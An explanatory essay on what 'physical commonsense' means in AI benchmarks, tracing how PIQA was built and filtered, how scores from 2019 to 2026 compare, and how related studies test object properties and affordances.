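# What Counts as Physical Commonsense in AI Benchmarks

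## What the term physical commonsense refers to

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of the properties and uses of ordinary objects and of how they relate in space and time. Examples include knowing that a mug holds soup, that wet cardboard goes soft, and that a jar's lid has to come off before the jam comes out. Most people learn it by handling things and hardly think of it as knowledge. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term mainly refers to something researchers test with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They count how many questions an AI system gets right. A well-known benchmark is *PIQA* (Physical Interaction: Question Answering), published by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues in 2020.

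Bisk and colleagues begin their paper by asking whether someone without a brush should apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick.

Given a choice between a cotton swab and a toothpick for applying eyeshadow, almost anyone who wears eyeshadow, or has watched someone put it on, will pick the swab. Eyeshadow is usually a powder, and the swab's soft, fibrous tip can pick it up and release it. A toothpick is hard, narrow and smooth, so it would hold hardly any powder, and its point could injure the eye. A person can work this out without measurements or physics lessons. She doesn't need to have tried it either, because she knows enough about swabs from dabbing on ointment. In *Commonsense Reasoning*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (1990) treats doing without numbers as typical of everyday physical reasoning. For example, people know that a kettle on a flame heats up, and that a higher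 flame heats it faster, without needing to know the rate.

### Commonsense knowledge

AI researchers use "common sense" to mean the millions of basic facts that most people know and therefore leave out when they talk or write, whereas in ordinary speech it means good judgement. These facts hold by default but allow exceptions. For example, it is useful to know that birds fly, even though penguins don't.

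Davis has offered two rough definitions of common sense. The 1990 article defines it as what every schoolchild knows, together with the methods for drawing obvious conclusions from that knowledge. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, defines it as what a typical seven-year-old knows, apart from what children learn from books or at school. Davis does not try to be precise here, but the second definition excludes facts such as the boiling point of nitrogen. It also includes much that has nothing to do with objects, such as what people want, what they believe, and the fact that a museum can own a painting.

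Physical commonsense is one part of commonsense knowledge, and in practice it is hard to separate from the rest. In an example Davis takes from Beatrix Potter, Peter Rabbit eats nothing, says he would like to go home, and soon drops half the onions. Five-year-olds follow this easily, but Davis finds that it involves concepts of quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans and speech acts. The physics is only the inference that Peter was holding the onions and that they are now on the ground.

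Other examples are more purely physical. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus ask whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and whether a polyester shirt can be made into a salad. Nobody needs to ask these questions, so they sound silly and hardly anybody has written down the answers.

### Reporting bias

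Reporting bias is the tendency of text to leave out what everyone takes for granted. Bisk and colleagues allude to the stock example of a computer that assumes all sheep are black. People often write "black sheep" but seldom "white sheep", because readers already assume sheep are white. A program that learns colours by counting which words occur together will therefore wrongly conclude that sheep are usually black.

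In 2020, physical knowledge looked like a special problem for language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text. These models had made good progress on questions about news stories and encyclopedia entries, subjects on which people write at length, but people rarely write at length about things like the softness of cotton swabs. Bisk and colleagues asked whether a system could learn to answer physical questions reliably with no experience of the physical world. The best of the three models they tested, RoBERTa, chose the correct one of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 94.9% for people voting by majority.

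A survey from two years later, *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), is consistent with this diagnosis. It reports that the models of the time had mainly learned properties that texts state explicitly. They had learned that people drive boats and that boats need fuel, but they had trouble connecting the two facts.

The bias begins with what people think of, before they write anything. When Bisk and colleagues first asked workers to come up with tasks and tools for the benchmark without further guidance, the workers kept naming things found in a kitchen or garage, such as forks, knives, hammers and drills. They rarely thought of shower curtains or sidewalk chalk, though they may well have had both at home.

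None of this shows that text lacks physical knowledge altogether. Writers imply what is normal when they mention an exception. Someone who reads that bats are the only mammals capable of true flight can work out that cows do not fly. People also write instructions. The workers who wrote PIQA's questions took their ideas from instructables.com, a website of home projects, so at least some of what the benchmark asks about was already on the web. Bisk and colleagues found through web searches that some of RoBERTa's supposed mistakes were correct, and they thought it reasonable to expect that systems trained on enormous collections of web pages would one day beat people on the test.

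By October 2025 something close to that had happened, at least in English. *Global PIQA* (Chang and Arnett, 2025), a successor to PIQA that covers 116 language varieties, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97% on the English questions. The questions are new, and only 100 of them are in English, so the score is not exactly comparable with those from 2020. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a system must handle objects before it can answer questions like the one about eyeshadow. Reporting bias remains a fair explanation of why the 2020 models struggled, but it now looks weak as an argument that reading can never supply this kind of knowledge.

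### Two definitions

Bisk and colleagues define physical commonsense as "a common understanding of the physical properties and affordances of everyday objects". A property is a characteristic of an object. For example, a swab is soft and a toothpick is pointed. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an action that an object makes possible for a given agent, as a swab lets a human hand dab powder onto an eyelid. Properties and affordances are usually linked, since a swab is good for dabbing because it is soft.

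This wording covers objects and what one can do with them, but some of PIQA's questions fall outside it. Many of PIQA's answer pairs differ by a single word, sometimes "before" or "after", or "top" or "bottom". To choose correctly, a person has to know which step comes first or how objects are positioned relative to each other.

Chang and Arnett define physical commonsense reasoning as "a broad collection of related tasks" that rely on knowledge of physical properties, affordances, and physical and temporal relations. A physical relation is how one object stands to another, such as being in, on or under it, being heavier than it, or fitting inside it. A temporal relation is the order or duration of physical steps and the states they leave behind. For example, cake batter has to go into the tin before the tin goes into the oven, and after an hour in the oven it has become cake.

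Physical commonsense was defined in 2020 as an understanding, which a person or perhaps a machine can have, and in 2025 as a collection of tasks. Tasks can be added to a collection without anyone having to say what they all have in common, and Chang and Arnett use that freedom. One of their questions, in Yoruba, is whether to thin palm oil before cooking by heating it or by adding cold water. Another, in Vietnamese, is whether the puppets in Vietnam's water puppet theatre are made of a local paper or a local wood. The palm oil question would easily fit the 2020 definition. The puppet question looks like one about an art form, but a person who has never seen a performance could still guess wood, because paper puppets would not last long in water. Whether the question tests physical commonsense seems to depend on how the person gets to the answer.

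Chang and Arnett call their definition of physical commonsense "fairly broad" and do not guarantee that every question tests it in a strict sense. They write that some questions might fit better under social commonsense, cultural knowledge or common knowledge. The distinction between broad and strict definitions is useful for other benchmarks too. A strict definition admits only knowledge of objects and their behaviour, while a broad one also admits customs and local facts.

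Researchers also differ on whose knowledge counts as common. Davis's seven-year-old would probably struggle with some of PIQA, which has questions about nonstick muffin pans and the best way to pierce ears. Bisk and colleagues had adults in mind. They removed questions on which their checkers often disagreed, and these tended to require expert knowledge, such as woodworking vocabulary. Chang and Arnett asked contributors for questions that an average native speaker of the question's language would likely get right. A seven-year-old, an American adult and an average speaker of Yoruba share much of their physical knowledge but not all of it, so a question can be common sense by one of these standards and specialist knowledge by another.

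Researchers outside this family of benchmarks use the term differently. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), which studies language models that control an agent in a 3D environment, extends physical commonsense to tracking hidden objects, using tools, and predicting the effects of gravity and momentum. *Generative Physical AI in Vision* (2025), a survey, lists inconsistent definitions as one of the main obstacles to evaluation because they make models hard to compare. That seems right, since a high score on a test that covers momentum is no reason to expect a high score on one that covers puppet theatre.

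### From writing the knowledge down to testing for it

The benchmarks define physical commonsense in one sentence. Four decades earlier Patrick Hayes, a computer scientist then at the University of Essex, wanted to write out the knowledge itself. Hayes's "Naive Physics Manifesto" of 1978 was a plan for putting into formal logic what people believe about the physical world before anyone teaches them science. The work was to cover the whole range of everyday physical phenomena in reasonable detail, with many facts for each concept and a single formal framework throughout. Programs that used the knowledge would come later. Hayes divided the work into clusters of closely related ideas, among them liquids, support, and inside and outside, and proposed that a committee share them out, but the committee never met. Davis surveyed the field in 2017 and found a small and scattered literature, with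 formal treatments of inferences such as that a bathtub with the water running and the drain closed will eventually overflow. Two obstacles were the size of the job and the lack of any way to decide what belonged to naive physics. Hayes recalled once arguing for two hours about whether a room contains the pictures on its walls.

Benchmark writers collect questions that a person with physical commonsense should get right, and they treat the score as a sign of that knowledge without listing what the knowledge includes. How good a sign it is depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is named for. People who read cookbooks but cannot cook may do well on a written quiz about recipes, and systems trained on many household tips might likewise do well on PIQA.

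Bisk and colleagues seem to have worried about something similar. They expected that a later system might match people on PIQA by training heavily on a lot of similar material, but wrote that "this is very much not the point". They wanted systems to learn about the world by interacting with it before learning language. A test with two written answers per question cannot show whether a system learned this way.

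For construct validity, the most important distinctions are those between physical commonsense and intuitive physics, social or cultural knowledge, and plain facts. The eyeshadow question involves all three distinctions. A person might answer it by picturing the toothpick scraping across the lid. This is mental simulation, which means predicting an outcome by running an approximate model of the scene in the mind. It is one account of intuitive physics, people's ability to predict how objects will move or behave in a particular scene. Bisk and colleagues put intuitive physics close to the centre of what PIQA tests, which they describe as the ability to link text to "a robust intuitive-physics model of the world". Chang and Arnett treat intuitive physics as much narrower than their own subject.

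Answering the question also depends on knowing that people colour their eyelids. Someone from a community without eyeshadow could know all about cotton and wood and still not know what the tool is for. Under a strict definition of physical commonsense, this cultural knowledge is only background to the question, but under a broad definition it can be what the question tests.

Or the person might have read the tip in a magazine and remembered it, in which case answering requires no reasoning about soft and pointed things. Chang and Arnett partly accept such remembered facts as physical commonsense. They kept questions about the locations of cities and famous monuments, which they counted under what they call a loose definition.

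## How PIQA turns the definition into test questions

Bisk and colleagues define physical commonsense by the properties and affordances of everyday objects, but they give no rule for deciding whether a particular question fits the definition. Paid online workers made that decision as they wrote thousands of questions. Other workers checked the questions, those they disagreed on were dropped, and a filtering program removed more, leaving the set that PIQA uses.

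Each PIQA item gives a short goal and two candidate solutions, exactly one of which is correct. The goal usually describes a state of affairs a person wants, and each solution describes a procedure for reaching it. This format suits knowledge of how to do things and tests other physical knowledge only indirectly. For instance, the fact that ice floats can decide a question only if a worker thinks of a task in which floating matters.

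### Collecting the questions

At first, Bisk and colleagues asked workers for a task and a tool to do it with, and mostly got the forks and hammers already mentioned. People tend to think of the standard way to reach a goal, which usually involves an object made for that purpose. They are more likely to think of a hammer for driving nails than a shower curtain for keeping paint off a floor. A test built from such answers would have covered the best-known uses of the best-known tools, which is probably also the part of physical knowledge that people write about most.

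Bisk and colleagues gave each worker a link to a project on instructables.com, usually one with pictures of each step and a list of tools. The projects came from six categories: costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop. Bisk and colleagues describe most of them as rare but unsurprising. Few people have made a backpack out of duct tape, for example, but most people know what duct tape is like and wouldn't be puzzled by the idea. The projects reminded workers that objects have uses other than the obvious one.

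Each instruction also relies on the ones before it, so a worker who takes an idea from the middle of a project has to state what is already in place and what the result should be. Bisk and colleagues asked for two examples per project partly because one of them would then be likely to come from a later step.

The sample project in the published version of the workers' form is called "1 Sock, 3 Products". The worker glances at it, or picks another project, and writes down two tasks that it brings to mind, without summarising the project. The worker then writes the solution, which is what they would tell someone who wanted to do the task. According to the form, a clever solution is even better, provided it is correct. Finally, the worker writes the "trick", a similar answer that would lead the person into a mistake. The trick has to be subtle, so swaps as crude as motor oil for cooking oil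 are not allowed.

On the form, the worker also confirms that the goal makes sense by itself and requires physical knowledge. This check is the closest the process came to applying the definition, and as far as the published form shows, workers decided for themselves what "physical" meant.

The wrong answers probably shaped the questions more than the definition did. The easiest way to make a good answer subtly wrong is to change one thing in it, and workers did this by adding a "not", altering a number, or swapping an action or object for a related one that wouldn't work. The question then tests whatever the worker changed. If the worker changed the word "before", for example, it tests the order of steps. This would explain why so many PIQA questions are about order and position, though the definition mentions neither.

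To qualify, a worker had to tell well-formed examples from vague ones more than 80% of the time. Other workers then checked each batch for correctness, and Bisk and colleagues dropped workers who often disagreed with the rest. They also dropped questions on which checkers disagreed, so "common" in PIQA means common among these workers, who did the work in English. Checkers could press a button to highlight the words that differed between two solutions, which made them considerably faster and more accurate, so part of PIQA's difficulty seems to be noticing the difference.

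Seeding with instructions only partly produced the preference for atypical solutions that Bisk and colleagues wanted. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026), which uses PIQA and other benchmarks to track what language models learn during training, quotes one question about how to get soap off clean dishes (rinse them in water) and another about how to tell that baked goods are done (they turn golden brown). Many recipes contain the phrase "golden brown". The links steered workers away from forks and hammers, but toward topics on which people write instructions, even though PIQA was built because text leaves physical knowledge out.

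### Filtering with AFLite

People who write thousands of test questions fall into habits that can give away the answers. Researchers call these giveaways annotation artifacts. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark in which a system has to work out what an ambiguous word refers to. It gives the example of a monkey that loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can solve this by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

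PIQA uses AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), an algorithm that finds and deletes questions a very simple program can answer.

1. Train a language model briefly on a small share of the questions, and set that share aside.
2. Use the model to convert each remaining question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Draw a random sample of *m* questions and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. A linear classifier only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Let it predict the answers to all the questions outside the sample.
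4. Repeat step 3 until there are *n* classifiers, each with its own random sample.
5. Give each question a score, the share of its predictions that were right.
6. Delete the *k* questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores reach a threshold τ.
7. Go back to step 3. Stop when a round deletes fewer than *k* questions or when no more than *m* are left.

For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues set *m* to 10,000, *n* to 64, *k* to 500 and τ to 0.75. They started with about 47,000 questions, so in the first round each question fell outside roughly 50 of the 64 samples. If 40 of those 50 classifiers got it right, its score was 0.8, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. That score was also above τ, so the question was a candidate for deletion. About a quarter of the questions, 12,282, were left at the end. Before filtering, the embeddings of questions with answer 1 and answer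 2 formed visibly separate clusters. AFLite reduced a standard measure of that separation from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting questions at random reduced it only to 2.51, so AFLite was clearly removing something systematic.

Bisk and colleagues trained BERT, a Google language model, on 5,000 of their questions, then used its embeddings to run the AFLite filter on PIQA. They do not report how many questions the filter deleted.

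A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), reports that AFLite can remove examples with biases that no one had identified in advance. But the algorithm doesn't distinguish giveaways from knowledge. Suppose BERT had learned from its training text that knives are sharp. A linear classifier could then use that information in the embeddings, questions about sharp knives would score high, and AFLite would delete them just as it would the example about the monkey and his toys. PIQA therefore leaves out some questions that were easy for BERT in 2019, whether BERT relied on knowledge or on giveaways.

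Filtering with BERT also affected the ranking of models. BERT came last of the three models tested, although it beat the original GPT on most other benchmarks of the time. Bisk and colleagues attributed its low rank to the filtering. The title of *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes the problem.

### The finished questions

PIQA has over 16,000 training pairs, about 2,000 for validation and about 3,000 for testing. Goals average 7.8 words, and right and wrong solutions both average 21.3. The words used in right and wrong solutions overlap by at least 85% for each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A system therefore can't do well just by choosing the longer answer or looking for words that tend to appear in right or wrong ones.

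The most frequent adjectives in PIQA include "dry", "clean", "hot", "small", "sharp" and "flat". Bisk and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions are about physical things. The adjectives do indicate the subject matter, but the answer to a question about hot, sharp objects can depend on something other than heat or sharpness.

In roughly 60% of the pairs, the two solutions differ by only one or two words. Bisk and colleagues argue that if two solutions differ in a single phrase, the question by definition tests understanding of that phrase. This is slightly oversimplified, because the phrase has to be understood in its setting, and three of their own examples show how much the setting can matter.

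One PIQA question gives the goal of separating egg whites from the yolk with a water bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and release. The wrong one is to press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing. Both solutions say that this creates suction and lifts the yolk, so the word "suction" doesn't help distinguish them. Squeezing drives air out of the bottle. On release, the plastic springs back, the pressure inside drops, and the air outside pushes the yolk up into the neck. If the person keeps pushing, the bottle can't spring back. To answer by reasoning, someone has to know that thin plastic springs back and see that the release must come after the contact. Bisk and colleagues use this item to illustrate what they mean by an intuitive-physics model of the world, though here too a person might simply remember the answer.

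One PIQA question asks how to find something lost on the carpet. The two proposed solutions are to put a solid seal or a hair net on the end of a vacuum cleaner and turn it on. Either would keep an earring out of the machine, but only the net lets air through, and the vacuum can't pick anything up without airflow. Bisk and colleagues list this as a question about a material being porous. It fits even a strict definition of physical commonsense, because hardly anyone has done this and the answer follows from what everybody knows about nets and vacuum cleaners. The reader still has to assume that the lost thing is small and that its owner wants it back.

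One PIQA question asks how to make sure that all the clocks in a house are accurate. One answer is to put a solar clock outside a sunny window and, once a month, have one person stand next to it shouting the time while another goes from clock to clock. The other is to replace all the wind-up clocks with digital ones, set them once, and check the batteries once a year. Bisk and colleagues classify this as "commonsense convenience" and concede that both answers may be technically correct, but the digital clocks are the preferred answer because they are less trouble.

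This item mostly tests a judgement about effort. Someone could know everything about sundials and quartz and still have to judge how much trouble a household will put up with. The preferred answer is also not quite true, since a plain digital clock needs resetting wherever the clocks change in spring and autumn. The item falls outside a strict definition of physical commonsense but arguably fits a broad one. Bisk and colleagues do not report how many such items there are.

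Short descriptions of PIQA rarely cover the clocks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says correct answers depend on intuitive physics, affordances and procedural knowledge. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of how language models split text into pieces, even expands the acronym as "Physical Intuition Question Answering". "Procedural knowledge" seems the best of these labels, because the workers started from pages of instructions.

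### The results of 2019

Bisk and colleagues trained three models on PIQA's training pairs and then tested them. For each question, a model processed the goal with each solution separately, and a final layer turned the two results into a probability for each solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 67.1 | 66.8 |
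| GPT | 70.9 | 69.2 |
| RoBERTa | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| People | 94.9 | not measured |

The gap between people and models is smaller than these figures suggest. Bisk and colleagues tested people only on the validation questions, because the test answers were on a blind leaderboard and even the researchers couldn't see them. The fair comparison for the human score is therefore RoBERTa's 79.2% on the same questions, a gap of about 16 points rather than 18. The human score is also a majority vote among people who had all scored at least 90% in the qualification round, and voting cancels out individual mistakes. Three people who were each right 86% of the time and made mistakes independently would reach about 95% by voting.

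Because so many pairs differ in one word, Bisk and colleagues could sort RoBERTa's answers by that word. RoBERTa was right on 90% of the questions where the word was "spoon", 75% where it was "water" and 66% where it was "freeze". On "before", "after", "top" and "bottom", it scored about the same as chance. For example, it wrongly answered a question about whether to push a straw through a strawberry from the top or the bottom to pop off the stem. The stem is at the top, so the straw has to go in from the bottom.

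They attribute the difference between spoons and water to how varied the wrong substitutes are. Sharp or pronged objects rarely work in place of a spoon, so workers who replaced "spoon" with "fork" or "knife" nearly always produced the same sort of bad answer. Water has many uses, and workers replaced it with milk, alcohol and other household liquids, each wrong for its own reason. This is plausible, but RoBERTa had also trained on thousands of PIQA questions, and it may have learned that "spoon" is usually a better answer than "fork" without learning why a fork is bad for soup. AFLite should have removed the most obvious patterns of this kind, but probably not all of them.

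The numbers for single words are also rough. In the training set, 300 questions depended on the word "water". If the word was equally common in the much smaller validation set, the 75% comes from fewer than 40 questions and has a standard error of around 7 points. That is too few to show that these questions were harder for RoBERTa than average. The near-chance results on order and position are more convincing, because they are far below the average and are similar across four related words.

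The supposed mistakes that a web search showed to be correct also point to a problem with the answer key. The collection process makes such cases almost inevitable. A worker wrote each trick intending it to fail, and other workers agreed that it looked wrong, but nobody had to test it. The key therefore records what people expected to work. That is usually what does work, but a system that knows an unusual method that works can lose points for choosing it.

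### Scores and users in 2026

As of November 2026, the highest PIQA score on LLM Reference, a website that collects results from developers' own documents, is 96.0%, for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which is above the human score of 94.9%. The site's other entries are much lower, including 84.4% for Tencent's Hy4 flash Base, 84.7% for DeepSeek-V3, and 69.8% for the smallest of Apple's OpenELM models. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 81.8% in 2022. Tencent's model is less than three points above that, although language models improved greatly at nearly everything else in the four years between them, so these scores may not all measure the same thing.

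Baidu's PIQA score probably doesn't measure the same thing as the scores usually reported for base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Baidu gives its model five worked examples first and marks the result "EM", which normally stands for exact match, meaning that the model writes an answer and the tester compares it with the key. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes the usual method for base models, as applied to PIQA's 1,838 validation questions. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each solution as a continuation of the goal, and counts the more probable one as the model's choice. A model tested this way never sees the two solutions together, and it can get a question wrong because the incorrect solution is more smoothly worded.

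Even small changes in this method affect the scores. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) compares five models with about 1.7 billion parameters each. Their PIQA scores range from 70.5% to 72.7% when based on raw probabilities. Correcting for solution length narrows the range to 71.1% to 72.1%, and the best model's lead nearly disappears. The standard error is about one point, so PIQA hardly separates these models.

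These scores are also not comparable with RoBERTa's. RoBERTa had thousands of practice questions from PIQA itself, whereas base models now get a handful of examples or none. On the other hand, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes PIQA's validation split as public, so a recent model may have met some of the questions in its training data. And because a coin gets 50%, every PIQA score looks better than it is. *What Improves During Pretraining?* corrects for this with the formula

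$$\text{acc}_{norm} = \frac{\text{acc}_{raw} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

which puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. A raw 72% on PIQA becomes 0.44, RoBERTa's 77.1% becomes 0.54, and the human 94.9% becomes 0.90.

PIQA's main users today are people who train base models and small models. Chang and Arnett note that the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 still included it. *K2-V2* (2025) includes it among 19 benchmarks for base-model checkpoints. *Arkios* (2026), on a small English-Nepali model, reports a score of 72.6% on a sample of 500 questions, but only "for completeness". PIQA takes little compute to run on such models, and scores in the low seventies leave plenty of room to improve.

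Developers of the strongest models have largely stopped using the original PIQA. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 frontier models and kept the 133 benchmarks with results for at least eight of them. They class eight of these as reasoning benchmarks, including Global PIQA but not the original PIQA.

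## Object properties and affordances

A PIQA score mixes knowledge of objects with knowledge of how to use them. Other researchers have tried to test the two separately. Most borrow the word "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson but usually mean something simpler by it than he did.

### Gibson's idea and the simpler version

A property, such as a chair's weight, is a characteristic of the object alone. An affordance also depends on the agent, because Gibson's affordances are the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, give the example of a chair, which might afford sitting for a person but not for an elephant. In an example from Glenberg and Robertson (2000), *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, an adult can lift a chair to hold off snarling dogs, but a small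 child can't.

Glenberg and Robertson think that what people can do with an object also depends on what they have learned and what they want. The same object can be a seat to someone who is tired and a step to someone who needs to change a light bulb. Gibson thought that animals perceive affordances directly, whereas Glenberg and Robertson hold that people can at least learn to detect new ones.

Most benchmarks leave the agent out. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, openly adopt a simpler definition, in which an object's affordances are the actions that humans take with it. Boots, for example, afford wearing, lacing up and kicking off. This definition treats affordances as facts about the object and assumes that the agent is an ordinary adult. It also covers only what people usually do with an object, not everything they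 could do with it. A boot can carry water, but hardly anyone asked about boots would mention that.

This is a reasonable simplification for a quiz written by adults for adults. But it means a system could do well by learning a long list of objects and their uses, without considering anyone's body. Such a system might go wrong on a question about a toddler or a person with one arm in a cast, and its quiz score would not show this weakness. The agent matters much more in tests where a robot has to pick things up with its own gripper.

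Knowledge about a shoe includes its properties, such as a rubber sole and a toe thinner than the heel, and its customary use, which is walking. If a door keeps blowing shut, someone can also push the toe of the shoe under it, where the thin end fits into the gap and the rubber grips the floor. A person who does this without ever having seen it done has worked out an affordance from the shoe's properties and the problem at hand.

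Walking in a shoe and using it as a doorstop are both affordances, so the customary use differs from the improvised one in how the person came to know it. This difference is hard to test because many people have written about using shoes as doorstops, and a system that gives this answer may have read it. Researchers who want to test improvised uses have to find ones that nobody has written down or hide from the system what the object is.

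### Shirts, glasses and wet feet

Glenberg and Robertson wanted to show that understanding a sentence takes more than knowing which words tend to occur together, so they made up new uses for objects and compared people with a program called latent semantic analysis (LSA). LSA represents each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers, computed from the documents the word appears in. Words that appear in similar documents get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is near 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words whose vectors point the same way.

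In one of their 18 scenarios, Marissa has gone camping without her pillow, so she fills an old sweater with leaves, water, or clothes, depending on the version. Leaves would make a tolerable pillow and water would not, but both words have about equally low LSA similarity to "pillow". Across all the scenarios, the average cosine was 0.06 for both the possible and the impossible substitutes, and 0.25 for obvious choices such as clothes.

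Twenty-four students then rated how much sense each sentence made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7. Among students who did this first, the possible substitutes averaged 4.32, the impossible ones 1.31 and the obvious ones 6.10. LSA's cosines did not predict the ratings within any of the three groups, but separate ratings of how easy the scene was to imagine did, with correlations of 0.90 or more.

The result could have come from the choice of objects, since putting water in a sweater might seem silly whatever the purpose. A second experiment, with 40 students, therefore used the same object in both the possible and impossible versions. In one story, Kate is cleaning up after a party. She either sticks her broom in the air to get gum off a ceiling tile or a floor tile, or gets down on her knees to scrape beer off one of the two. The possible versions averaged 5.34 and the impossible ones 2.25,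 though the cosines were again nearly identical. In a third experiment, students read sentences with invented verbs. In one, Sebastian was driven mad by a fly, so he rolled up his *Newsweek*, waited for the fly to land, and "magazined it". Students paraphrased such sentences as intended 96% of the time when the story made the action possible, and 32% of the time when it didn't.

Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people understand these sentences by fitting together the actions that the objects allow, and that theories like LSA can't explain this. The experiments support the claim about LSA, but they are much weaker evidence about text-trained programs in general, because Glenberg and Robertson chose the sentences so that LSA couldn't tell them apart, and a better program might have been able to.

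The researchers also considered whether the students had already learned that leaves can go in a pillow. They replied that they had made up the uses themselves, and that nobody would give "newspaper" as the first word that "face" brings to mind. This is a good reply to the idea that the students remembered the whole use. But people do remember that paper keeps off wind, and the new use may be only a small step from there.

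Twenty-two years later, Jones and colleagues gave the 18 scenarios to three newer language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. In their example, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. The main measure was surprisal, which is

$$-\log_2 p(\text{word})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the word in that place. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3, and less likely words have higher values. A model that is sensitive to affordances should give "glasses" a higher surprisal than "shirt".

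GPT-3 did so reliably across the scenarios (p = 0.003), but BERT and RoBERTa did not. The likely explanation is GPT-3's size and its much larger training set. It has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), while the other two have about 340 million each.

Jones and colleagues also repeated the rating task with people, keeping the answers of 123 students, each of whom saw only one version of each scenario. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variance in how sensible people rated the actions, while whether the action was possible explained 34%. People also rated towels above shirts, a difference that did not appear in GPT-3's surprisal.

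Jones and colleagues take this to mean that statistics about words still cannot account for affordances. That is fair if it means only that GPT-3's probabilities didn't reproduce human judgements. But the comparison favours Glenberg and Robertson's labels, because they sorted the sentences into possible and impossible by their own judgement, which should predict other people's ratings well. Surprisal measures how unlikely a word is, not whether the action would work. Drying one's feet with a shirt would work and drying them with glasses would not, but a writer is unlikely to mention either. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) similarly reports that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

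Jones and colleagues list things other than a body that GPT-3 may have lacked, including innate concepts and a capacity for deliberate reasoning. They also cite a 2012 study that added people's ratings of perceptual features to a text-based model and got the human order for these scenarios, with obvious tools first, workable substitutes next and unworkable ones last. LSA may therefore have lacked information about how things look and feel, and a program can get some of that from people's descriptions.

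No one seems to have fully repeated the study on the strongest models of 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing is an anecdote in a 2023 article for general readers by Glenberg and Cameron Jones, which The Decoder reposted as *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. This is wrong, because a light bulb without its base is a small glass bowl when turned upside down. The example is only one question to one model, which newer models have since replaced.

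### From objects to uses, and from uses to properties

Forbes and colleagues tested whether models could link an object's name, its properties and its uses. They collected two datasets. In the first, online workers saw the names of 514 objects and judged which of 50 properties, such as "squishy" or "expensive", applied to each. In the second, workers judged the same properties for 1,024 objects in 220 photographs, and picked from a list of verbs the actions that first came to mind for each object. Three workers made each judgement, for a total of over 200,000 annotations.

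The photographs were included because an object's name leaves many of its properties unspecified. A bottle may be a glass drink bottle or a plastic shampoo bottle, which have different properties. An apple is edible unless it is rotten. Properties attributed to a kind of object often hold only for typical examples.

A model had to decide whether an object and a use went together, such as "boots" and "lace up". The F1 score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right with the share of true pairs it found, and a perfect score is 1. With all the decisions pooled, BERT scored 0.88 and a human expert scored 0.80. The task was easy, though, since always giving the most common answer for each verb scored 0.82. People also often write "lace up your boots", so a model can learn the link directly from text.

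The test from uses to properties was harder. The model got a use without the object's name and had to decide which properties the object would have. For instance, something a person can plug in probably needs electricity, and something that shatters is probably rigid. Averaged over the uses, BERT scored 0.36 and the expert 0.65. Averaged over the properties, BERT scored 0.25, about the same as random guessing, and the expert 0.67.

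Forbes and colleagues concluded that models had learned the associations people write down but not the implications they leave unsaid. The evidence for a gap between models and people is weaker than it looks, because the human scores come from one expert who answered 50 questions per task without seeing the photographs. When all the decisions are pooled instead of averaged by use or by property, BERT scores 0.37 and the expert 0.40.

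They also found no clear relation between how often people write about a property and how well BERT predicted it. They inferred that only new designs, not more data, would give models this skill. That was a strong conclusion to draw from one generation of models. Later language models do much better on household questions, as the English results on Global PIQA show, though they also had kinds of training that BERT did not.

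### PROST and NEWTON

*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) was designed to be much simpler than PIQA and covers a few concepts that anyone can learn by handling things. In a typical question, someone on a balcony lets go of four things, among them a pillow and a glass, and the system has to pick the one most likely to break. Another question asks which of four objects would send a hockey puck farthest if they all hit it at the same speed, so the system has to know which object is heaviest.

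PROST has 18,736 questions but contains far fewer facts. It covers mass, height, circumference and direction, and six affordances, such as whether things stack, roll or break. For each affordance, PROST uses five objects that have it and five that don't. For example, glasses, eggs, mirrors, plates and bottles break, while balls, coins, pens, pillows and shirts do not. A program generates 2,400 questions from these ten objects by putting one object from one group with three from the other, in every order, and asking which is most or least likely to break.

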